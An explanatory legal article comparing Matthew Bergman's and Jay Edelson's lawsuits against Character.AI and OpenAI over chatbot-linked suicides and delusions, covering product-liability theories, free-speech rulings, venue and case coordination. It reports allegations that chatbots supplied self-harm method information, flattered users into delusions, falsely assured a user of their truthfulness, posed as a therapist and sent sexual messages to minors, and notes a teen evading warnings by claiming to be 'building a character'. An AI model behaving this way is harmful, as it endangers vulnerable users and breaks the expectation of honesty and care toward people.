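# Matthew Bergman's chatbot lawsuits and Jay Edelson's Raine v. OpenAI compared

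## Who brought these cases, and for whom?

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over suicides, suicide attempts and mental breakdowns that they blame on the products. Two law firms brought the best-known of these suits. Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center, in Seattle, sued Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, and in November 2025 it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Jay Edelson's firm, Edelson PC, had already filed Raine v. OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died that April, aged 16. A small non-profit legal group, the Tech Justice Law Project, worked with both firms.

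The families' accounts are still allegations. Their complaints are unusually detailed because they quote chat logs at length, but the families' lawyers chose the extracts. In mid-November 2025, OpenAI had not filed an answer in any of the eight California cases that Bergman wanted to combine, and the exchange of evidence had not begun, according to the petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Order Re* (2026).

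### The two lawyers

Bergman worked on product injury cases before he turned to technology. He founded Bergman Draper Oslund Udo, a firm that sues over asbestos disease, and has recovered more than $1 billion for clients, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). He set up the centre in 2021 to make technology companies put consumer safety "to the forefront of their economic analysis". The idea is that a company will build a safer product once it pays more in damages for the unsafe one than it earns from it. A single lawsuit rarely leads to damages that large. The centre's press releases end with an offer of free consultations to other families, and by November 2025 it and the Tech Justice Law Project were investigating dozens more claims against OpenAI.

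Edelson became known for privacy and consumer cases against technology companies. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the press release that announced Raine, credits him with over $5 billion in verdicts and settlements as lead counsel. Like Bergman's total, this figure is the lawyer's own. Edelson represents publishers in a copyright class action against Anthropic, and he won a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) that keeps Clearview AI's face recognition off the private market. Those cases concern a company's conduct towards thousands of people at once, whereas Raine is about one boy, though his parents also want a court to order changes to ChatGPT for everyone.

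### What they have to prove

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone. Under strict product liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Proving the second point is hard in a suicide case because the jury will also hear about other things in the person's life that may have contributed.

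A design defect is a danger that comes from a product's design, so every copy has it. A ladder model too narrow to stand steadily has a design defect, while a single ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect. California has two tests for design defects, and Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., Complaint* (2025) relies on both. A design fails the first test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The Raines' lawyers argue that no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then supply instructions for self-harm. A design fails the second test if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the dispute is usually over whether a safer design was available. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's software could already cut off requests for copyrighted material, but the company did not apply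 the same block to self-harm.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, based on a maker's duty to tell users about dangers that it knew of or could have known of from the science of the day. Negligence, the fault-based claim, depends on whether the company took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. The Raines plead both the design and the missing warnings under strict liability and again under negligence. This protects them if a judge decides that a chatbot is not a product, because the strict liability claims would fail but the negligence claims may survive.

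When a user has died, the law treats the family's losses and the user's own as separate claims, as in Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*. The wrongful death claim belongs to the parents and covers the loss of their son's companionship, the funeral costs, and the support he might have given them later. The survival claim covers what Adam could have sued for had he lived, including his suffering before death, and makes punitive damages possible.

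### The suits against Character.AI

In order of filing, the cases run as follows. Edelson PC filed Raine, and Bergman's centre filed all the others.

| Filed | Plaintiff | Against | Court | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia | Character.AI | Federal, Florida | Death of her son Sewell Setzer III, 14 |
| December 2024 | Two families | Character.AI | Federal, Texas | Sexual abuse of two children by chatbots; encouragement of self-harm and violence |
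| 26 August 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior | Death of their son Adam, 16 |
| 16 September 2025 | Cynthia Peralta and William Montoya | Character.AI | Federal, Colorado | Death of Juliana Peralta, 13 |
| 16 September 2025 | "E.S." and "K.S." | Character.AI | Federal, Colorado | Obscene chats with their daughter "T.S.", 13 |
| 16 September 2025 | "P.J." | Character.AI | Federal, New York | Sexual chats with "Nina", 15, who attempted suicide |
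| 6 November 2025 | Christopher and Alicia Shamblin | OpenAI | Los Angeles Superior | Death of their son Zane, 23 |
| 6 November 2025 | Cedric Lacey | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior | Death of Amaurie Lacey, 17 |
| 6 November 2025 | Karen Enneking | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior | Death of her son Joshua, 26 |
| 6 November 2025 | Jennifer Fox | OpenAI | Los Angeles Superior | Death of her husband, Joe Ceccanti, 48 |
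| 6 November 2025 | Jacob Irwin, 30 | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior | Delusional disorder; weeks in hospital |
| 6 November 2025 | Hannah Madden, 32 | OpenAI | Los Angeles Superior | Delusions; loss of job and savings |
| 6 November 2025 | Allan Brooks, 48 | OpenAI | Los Angeles Superior | Delusions; loss of income and reputation |

"Character.AI" in the table stands for Character Technologies, the company behind the app, together with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google.

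Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. Garcia, a lawyer, alleges that soon after her son Sewell downloaded the app, he lost sleep, had trouble at school and withdrew from other people, while chatbot characters sent him romantic and sexual messages. She also alleges that when he wrote about suicide, no meaningful safeguard was triggered and the chatbot's messages kept returning to the subject. Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices* adds that one chatbot posed as a licensed therapist. Sewell died in February 2024. A May 2025 ruling let the case proceed.

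Google is a defendant because the plaintiffs claim it helped develop and finance the product. A Google spokesman denied this in the ABA Journal article *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, saying that the two companies were unrelated and that Google had never designed or managed Character.AI's models. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation but pointed to a separate, more restricted model for users under 18.

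The Texas suit widened the alleged harm beyond suicide. Two families claim that chatbots sexually abused their children and encouraged self-harm and violence, including the killing of parents who limited screen time. The three suits of September 2025, which the centre filed with the law firm McKool Smith, differ widely in severity. Juliana Peralta died in November 2023, three months before Sewell Setzer, after telling the app several times that she planned to take her life. Nina's mother read about Sewell's death in December 2024 and blocked the app; Nina then attempted suicide and survived. T.S.'s parents had locked down her phone and vetted every app she asked for, but in August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI anyway. They say obscene conversations left her isolated and confused, a harm that will be harder to value in damages than a death. But her case is an answer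 to the obvious defence that careful parents could have prevented the harm.

### Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and in October he used it to study California's driving rules. By late autumn, according to Edelson PC, he was writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he wrote that the possibility of suicide was calming. ChatGPT's reply was sympathetic and described the thought as one that brings many anxious people relief.

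His parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached, and produced messages that presented it as a closer friend than his brother. According to the amended complaint, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. He died on 11 April 2025.

OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence, according to the original complaint, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. These numbers may matter more to a jury than any single exchange. OpenAI would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable if its own software was flagging it repeatedly. The flags do not prove that anyone at the company saw them, but the Raines' theory of defect does not require that.

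The Raines sued three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, along with ten employees and ten investors whom they could not yet name. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that, on the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. ABA Journal quoted a statement in which the company also acknowledged that its systems had at times not "behave[d] as intended in sensitive situations".

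### The seven suits of November 2025

Ten weeks later, Bergman's centre and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman on one day. Fortune (2025) counted six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died. Bergman's Character.AI cases had all concerned children. In the adults' cases, the lawyers cannot rely on missing age checks or parental controls, so they have to argue that the design of GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT at issue in all seven suits and in Raine, was dangerous to anyone.

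The four deaths broadly resemble Adam Raine's. Zane Shamblin, a graduate student in Texas, had used ChatGPT as a study aid since October 2023. A third firm, the Lanier Law Firm, represents his parents, who are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Amaurie Lacey, of Georgia, was the only teenager among the four. Joshua Enneking, of Florida, spent his last hours describing his plans to the chatbot because its earlier messages had led him to expect that a human reviewer would then call for help. His mother's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law Project's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that no such review existed. Joe Ceccanti, of Oregon, came to believe that the chatbot was sentient. He stopped using it, had a breakdown and later started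 using it again.

The three survivors' cases have no counterpart in Raine. The fullest account is in Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025). Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin with no earlier psychiatric incidents, had used ChatGPT for coding for two years. In spring 2025 he began to discuss physics with it, and its replies praised his sketch of a theory of faster-than-light travel. He sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours in late May, and within days his mother took him to an emergency room. His lawyers say he spent 63 days in hospital, although the stays they give dates for add up to fewer than 60. The best evidence in the complaint is a psychiatrist's June 2025 diagnosis of "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions."

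That is more useful to him than the label his lawyers prefer. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* presents the new term as the name of a distinct condition, but the background reading on the same page includes a WIRED article headlined "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis At All".

Hannah Madden, of North Carolina, asked ChatGPT spiritual questions and received messages that praised her for leaving her job and made light of her debts. She later faced bankruptcy and eviction. Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether it was being truthful and was reassured each time, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). When he complained to OpenAI, a support agent eventually replied that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

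The coordination petition gets some of these facts wrong. It gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The centre's announcement of the suits has 26, and 32 is Madden's age, so a copying error seems likely. The petition also lists wrongful death among the claims of Irwin and Madden, who are both alive. The petition's ages for Irwin and Brooks match their own complaints, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint* (2025).

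### The group that worked with both firms

The Tech Justice Law Project, directed by Meetali Jain, filed Garcia with Bergman in 2024. In the summer of 2025 it investigated and began to prepare Raine, the first suit against OpenAI, and then joined with Edelson PC to file it. In a petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, Bergman's centre and Jain's group wrote that Raine was built "in large part" on the findings and claims of the Character.AI case. They had reason to stress their share of the credit, but the original Raine complaint of August 2025 confirms the partnership, since it lists Jain and two colleagues as counsel beside Edelson. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns over the design of technology, advised on both Garcia and Raine, and the two cases had the same press contact.

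Jain's group worked with Edelson only briefly. The amended Raine complaint of 22 October 2025 lists only lawyers from Edelson PC, and the petition of 14 November states that Jain's group "is no longer counsel". Neither document gives a reason. By then the group had filed the seven November suits with Bergman, and some of the Raine text reappeared in the group's work with him. The Raine complaint states that Adam's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", and nearly the same sentence ends the introductory paragraph of Irwin's amended complaint.

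The group, now called Tech Justice Law, was still representing Karen Enneking alongside Bergman's centre after February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project page on her case. Its website also carries a June 2026 complaint drawn up for the San Francisco court on behalf of the mother of the late Alice Carrier. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation, Complaint* (2026) lists the same seven claims, in the same order, that Edelson PC and the group had put on the cover of the Raine complaint.

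## How do the legal theories differ?

Every complaint rests on the claim that the chatbot is a product with a dangerous design. In their *Complaint* (2025), Raine and Raine blame five features of GPT-4o: persistent memory for personal details, a human-like manner that suggests empathy, flattery (which AI researchers call sycophancy), prompts to keep talking, and availability at any hour. Bergman's centre and the Tech Justice Law Project repeated this list almost word for word in their November petition for coordination, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), and applied it to all eight cases against OpenAI. Garcia (2025), who sued over a different product, raised a similar objection in Senate testimony when she criticised chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

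The Raines' lawyers allege that the features worked together. OpenAI switched memory on by default, and Adam left it on. Flattering replies won his trust and led him to confide in ChatGPT, which stored what he told it and used it to produce replies that seemed to come from someone who knew him well. Most of these features are harmless in most conversations, and some are useful, so the claim depends on their combined effect on a person in distress.

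Plaintiffs have a legal reason to focus on a chatbot's features. American courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, so a family that sued only over what a chatbot said would risk losing its strict liability claims early. A memory setting or a missing age check is easier to compare to a design defect in a physical product, such as a ladder.

The claims differ beyond this shared core. The table's entries for Garcia come from Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) and law professor Eric Goldman's critical commentary, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The entries for the November suits come from the petition.

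| | Garcia | Raine | November suits over four deaths | November suits by three survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence per se | Florida law on simulated sex with minors | No | California's assisted-suicide law; also manslaughter in Shamblin | No |
| Consumer protection | Florida's deceptive practices law | Unfair Competition Law | Unfair Competition Law | Unfair Competition Law |
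| Wrongful death | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unjust enrichment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Yes | No | No | No |
| Individuals sued | Two founders | Altman; unnamed employees and investors | Altman | Altman |

### A companion and a general assistant

Character.AI sells companionship with its characters, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that Adam Raine first used for chemistry homework. This difference affects both tests for a design defect. An ordinary consumer might expect a companion app, but not a homework tool, to encourage attachment, so the consumer-expectation test seems to favour the Raines. The other test weighs a product's risks against its benefits. OpenAI is in a better position than Character.AI on that test because it can point to the many ordinary uses of a product that had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025.

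Garcia also had to explain Google's part in an app that another company ran. The suits against OpenAI have no equivalent claims because OpenAI built both the model and the app. Garcia's unjust enrichment claim was that the defendants should, in fairness, give back what they gained from subscription fees and her son's personal data.

Raine depends more heavily on decisions made inside OpenAI. The lawyers allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also cite test results that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5 per cent in tests that ran over several turns. This is strong evidence because it comes from the defendant and concerns the kind of long conversation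 in which the alleged harm happened.

The moderation flags also distinguish Raine. According to the complaint, they rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. But the last image Adam uploaded scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. The lawyers present this as another failure, though OpenAI could also use it to argue that its software did not recognise the danger at the decisive moment.

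### One statute, two uses

The assisted-suicide claim looks like the clearest difference between the two firms' cases against OpenAI. Under California Penal Code section 401(a), anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony. In his four suits over deaths, Bergman argues that OpenAI was negligent because it breached this section, and negligence can lead to damages.

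Edelson's firm had cited the same section ten weeks earlier in a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, in which the Raines seek a refund of Adam's subscription fees and an injunction. They also allege that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The two firms make much the same accusation but seek different remedies. Bergman had also used negligence per se before, in Garcia, where the claim relied on a Florida statute.

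The word "deliberately" is an obstacle for both firms. A chatbot cannot commit a felony, so the plaintiffs have to attribute a deliberate act to OpenAI or to people who worked there. A failure to stop a conversation looks more like carelessness than a deliberate act. The Shamblins' manslaughter theory may avoid the problem because it relies on section 192(b), which covers involuntary manslaughter and does not require an intention to kill. Nobody faces prosecution through these civil claims.

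### The amended Raine complaint

Edelson PC amended the complaint on 22 October 2025. The original described a rushed launch and contradictory instructions, while Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed a working safeguard in two steps.

OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, the company replaced them with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, the model should let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but should not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

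The lawyers say that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. The documents are better evidence of the order of events than of that motive. The 2022 rule, as quoted, covered content that promoted or depicted self-harm, and the lawyers overstate it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The February version still said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI could also argue that an abrupt refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. However, a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to a person or a crisis line.

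Timing also complicates the lawyers' new account. The 2022 rule was no longer in force when Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, and his parents allege that ChatGPT was already giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025, before the second change. The lawyers also kept an older passage in the amended complaint, in which the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". They can reconcile this with their new account by distinguishing requests for instructions from conversations about suicide, but OpenAI will surely quote it.

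The Raines' amended complaint shifts its account of OpenAI's conduct from carelessness towards intent, but it makes the same seven legal claims as the August complaint and adds no intentional tort such as fraud or battery. The August complaint had already accused OpenAI of malice and "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Conscious disregard means knowing of a danger and carrying on anyway, which is worse than carelessness but doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone. The new allegations strengthen that accusation, and so the Raines' case for punitive damages.

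The lawyers also offer two explanations for one failure. On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The lawyers treat this statement as an admission of a defect, then call it a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. Both faults could be real, but a jury may want to know which one mattered.

### How large are the differences?

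Bergman's side told the court that the differences between the legal theories were slight. In their petition, they listed which plaintiffs had died, which were minors, and which suits included claims of negligence per se or manslaughter, and said there were "no other, appreciable differences". Edelson also sued unnamed employees and investors, but Bergman's side called this a matter of timing because the other plaintiffs planned to add such defendants later.

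The petitioners wanted one judge to handle the cases, so they had reason to stress the similarities. The cases do share a product, defendants and most of their claims. But the petitioners wrote that Adam Raine died of harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", a phrase they also used for the other deaths. The Raines' design claims concern dependency, encouragement and instructions for self-harm. Delusions involve a different mechanism, in which the chatbot confirms a false belief instead of challenging it, and they call for different medical evidence. This difference in the alleged injury matters more than any difference between the lists of claims, and it also exists among Bergman's own cases.

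### Judge Conway's ruling

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the motion to dismiss Garcia. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim, so the ruling did not decide why Sewell Setzer died.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She counted missing age checks and reporting tools as faults in the app. She acknowledged that the alleged harm came from the conversations, but reasoned that the app's design had made them possible.

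Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app does. He is right that the line is hard to draw for chatbots. Sycophancy is a trained tendency of the model, which sounds like design, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. The ruling does not bind California courts, but if they adopted Conway's distinction, the Raines would have strong claims about the missing cut-off and the lack of parental alerts. The survivors with delusions would have weaker claims, since their cases are largely about the content of the replies.

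Conway let the claims against Google proceed on two theories. The first is that Google made a component of the app, because the underlying model allegedly began at Google and the company helped build it into the app. The second is that Google aided and abetted the harm, because its employees had allegedly warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into the software's text, and Google later supplied cloud services suited to Character Technologies' needs. Goldman points out that evidence of what Google did after the warning could change this analysis. He also fears that the component theory would make any company that supplies a model liable for other firms' apps.

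Negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and the Florida negligence per se claim all survived. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the conduct was not legally outrageous enough and that it had targeted Sewell, not his mother. Edelson and Bergman's side left that claim out of the California suits, which makes sense for the Raines because a claim for their own distress would have faced the same objection.

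### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants in Garcia argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They relied on users' right to receive speech, and compared chatbot characters to video game characters and people on social media, as Verfassungsblog (2025) recounts. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, according to the Free Speech Center. But the company also had to persuade her that the output was speech, and the comparisons showed only that chatbots resembled protected media. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the argument again once there was evidence.

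The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, asked for an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objects that the order "presumes non-expressiveness" and overlooks several groups whose rights are at stake. It adds that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology made the related argument that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of the people who build and use it. EFF warns that without protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

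Garcia's lawyers answered by citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1980s case in which a court declined to consider the free-speech rights of a cat whose owners charged people to hear it talk. They argued that software has no more claim to such rights than the cat had. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Character Technologies replied with Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment protects "speech", whoever the speaker is. That is a good reply, because the court in *Miles* said little about the rights of the cat's audience.

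The plaintiffs' better answer is that they are suing over a product. But Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) overstates their victory by describing the core issue as whether the language model itself is defective. Judge Conway's ruling covered defects in the app and excluded its ideas and expressions.

FIRE seems right that strings of words are ordinarily speech, whatever produced them. Goldman agrees, though he thinks the defendants weakened their case by relying on listeners' rights instead of claiming the output as their own expression. But a ruling for FIRE's position would not have ended every claim, because speech can lead to liability and a missing age check is not obviously speech. The Character.AI cases later settled, which left the question open for the suits against OpenAI.

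### OpenAI's answer in Raine

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he had also written that people he trusted ignored his cries for help, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In a blog post, OpenAI complained that the original lawsuit had quoted the chats selectively.

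OpenAI's other defences concern how Adam used the product. Its terms bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid its use for self-harm. The company also cited a clause that limits its liability and under which people use the service at their own risk. It said Adam got round warnings by claiming to be "building a character", according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*.

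Edelson called the filing "disturbing". In a statement that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes, he accused OpenAI of ignoring "all of the damning facts we have put forward". He also said the company was blaming Adam for using the chatbot the way its makers had programmed it to work.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious point, but the Raines' lawyers had themselves quoted his statement that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. A death can have several substantial factors, and the defect need only be one of them. A known vulnerability may even help the Raines, because it made the danger easier to foresee.

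The 100 referrals are harder to dismiss because they show that a safeguard operated, but they are still compatible with the Raines' account. The Raines' lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, and the complaint describes replies that combined crisis resources with harmful information. A jury would have to read the exchanges to decide whether the referrals or the harmful information had more influence.

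The terms-of-use defence looks weaker. Minors can generally withdraw from contracts, and OpenAI would have trouble arguing that emotional use by teenagers was unforeseeable when Altman had acknowledged that they used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The defence may work better against the adults in Bergman's suits.

Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, fits these cases poorly because the families are suing over text that the companies' own software generated. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts, but that would stretch a law written for companies that host other people's content.

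### Proving the cause of a delusion

In cases involving adults with delusions, the plaintiffs first have to show that a chatbot can cause such an illness. The coordination petition says that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but a few lines later it refers more cautiously to worsening existing problems or contributing to new ones. It suggests that chatbots may aggravate aberrant salience, a tendency in people at risk of psychosis to find great significance in ordinary things. The evidence that chatbots contribute to psychosis is easier to accept than the evidence that they are the sole cause, and experts will have to separate the chatbot's effect from sleep loss, stress and an illness that might have begun anyway. The Raines have less difficulty showing causation because they can compare specific information in the chats with what Adam did.

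In other respects, the survivors have the easier task. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and a death, and no such act comes between the chats and a survivor's delusion. Survivors can also testify about what they believed and when. The content of a delusion may also indicate its source. Jacob Irwin's delusion concerned the physics theory that ChatGPT had praised, and his diagnosis also points to AI.

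Joe Ceccanti's case may be the hardest, because his widow has to link ChatGPT to a delusion and the delusion to his death, despite a break in his use of the chatbot.

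## Which courts did the lawyers choose, and why did they disagree over combining the cases?

Bergman's centre sued Character.AI in federal courts in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. It sued OpenAI in California state courts, where Edelson had already filed Raine. The change affected the rules that judges and juries would apply, and allowed Bergman's side to ask for a single judge to handle all the OpenAI cases, including Edelson's.

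### Federal and state courts

Product liability is mostly state law, but a federal court can hear a state-law claim when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The federal judge still applies state law, usually the law of the state where the injury happened. Judge Conway therefore applied Florida law in Garcia, and the Texas families sued partly under Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

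A defendant can usually move such a case from state court to federal court. The main exception is that a company sued in its home state's courts can't move the case just because the plaintiff lives elsewhere. Character Technologies and Google both have their headquarters in California, so they could have moved a suit that Garcia filed in a Florida state court. Her lawyers avoided that step by filing in federal court from the start.

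OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so the exception keeps Bergman's suits against it in state court, even though none of the seven users lived in California. The Raines had less choice because they are Californians and their complaint contains no claim under federal law, so a federal court could not have heard it.

Bergman's side could have sued in federal court in November 2025, and its petition for coordination does not explain why it chose state court instead. Two advantages probably influenced the choice. In California's state courts, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case, while a federal verdict normally has to be unanimous. California's appeal courts also decide what the state's product law means, while a federal judge can only predict how they would rule.

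Suing people where they live also avoids a dispute over jurisdiction. In Garcia, Character.AI's founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them. Conway kept them in the case because of their personal involvement with the product, according to Tech Justice Law, which thought this "especially notable" for future suits against founders. Altman could hardly raise the same objection in San Francisco. But the out-of-state plaintiffs may have to persuade a California judge that California law covers a death in Texas or Georgia, a problem the Raines do not have.

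### Arbitration and a $100 limit

Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury, usually in hearings closed to the public and with little chance of appeal. Many companies require it in their terms of service. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), the mother who brought the first-named claim in the Texas suit told a Senate subcommittee how it affected her family. She said that when her son was already living in a residential treatment centre, Character.AI relied on a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100.

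A.F. said the company had made clear that if she refused to arbitrate, she would be "stuck in appeals for years". She said she then filed for arbitration to have the contract declared void, and the company declined to take part. This is only her side's account, but the threat of delay was realistic. A company that fails to force a case into arbitration can appeal immediately, and since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Coinbase v. Bielski*, a federal trial judge must halt the case until that appeal is over. Under a California rule that took effect in 2024, state trial judges don't have to wait, although companies can argue that federal arbitration law overrides the rule. A lawyer who had just been through the Texas dispute would have had good reason to prefer a California state court the next time, though it is a guess that Bergman's side reasoned this way.

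### The settlements of January 2026

The Character.AI cases ended before a jury or an appeal court heard them. In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with the families in all four states on undisclosed terms.

Conway's ruling still stands after the settlement, and lawyers can cite it as an example of a federal judge allowing product claims over a chatbot app to proceed. It does not bind other judges, even in the same Florida courthouse. The case settled before it reached the stage at which she might have returned to the free-speech question.

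The families avoided years of appeals, which had been a specific threat for A.F. Later plaintiffs lost the chance of an appellate decision that might have helped or hurt them. The California suits against OpenAI became the most likely to produce such a decision.

### The petition

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing the seven suits, Bergman's centre, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm asked the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, to coordinate the suits with Raine. Under coordination, one judge manages the evidence and legal motions for every case. The cases stay separate, with their own facts and damages, and each can have its own trial.

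The procedure applies to cases in different courts. Bergman's side had filed four of its suits in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, and the speed of its petition suggests that it planned a combined proceeding from the start.

The petition's most practical argument for coordinating the eight cases was that it would avoid repeated work. According to the petition, on file with the Superior Court of California, preparing the cases would take depositions (sworn interviews before trial) of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of records. Without coordination, the same OpenAI engineers might have to testify about the same launch several times.

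The petitioners also wanted to avoid contradictory rulings. They expected OpenAI to challenge every complaint on similar grounds, including the First Amendment, and the judges would have almost nothing to guide them. No chatbot product case had gone to trial, and the only others pending were in federal courts far from California. Two judges could easily have disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product.

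Third, the petitioners argued that settlement of a mass dispute "is almost always premised" on gathering the cases together first, because a company wants to know that its payment will end all of it. They cited only their experience as evidence, but the point is plausible.

The best precedent the petitioners cited was *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, which involved about 600 breast implant cases. The trial judge had refused coordination because the implants, makers and injuries differed. The appeal court overruled him and said the coordinating judge could separate out any truly unusual case. The OpenAI cases had far more in common, since they concerned one version of one company's product, but there were only eight of them. The argument that separate cases would crowd the courts therefore depended on the dozens of further claims the petitioners said they were investigating.

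### The hearing and the order

In December, the Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider the petition (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, 2026). OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition before Judge Stephen Murphy heard arguments in San Francisco on 30 January 2026. Edelson's clients, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed it. The bank had sued on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoid delusions.

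A group of grieving families and OpenAI, the company they were suing, both wanted the cases combined, but two other plaintiffs did not. If the cases were combined, OpenAI would have to produce its executives and documents only once, before a single judge, and could negotiate with one set of lawyers. It had also asked for a pause in the litigation, in a motion due to be heard on 19 February.

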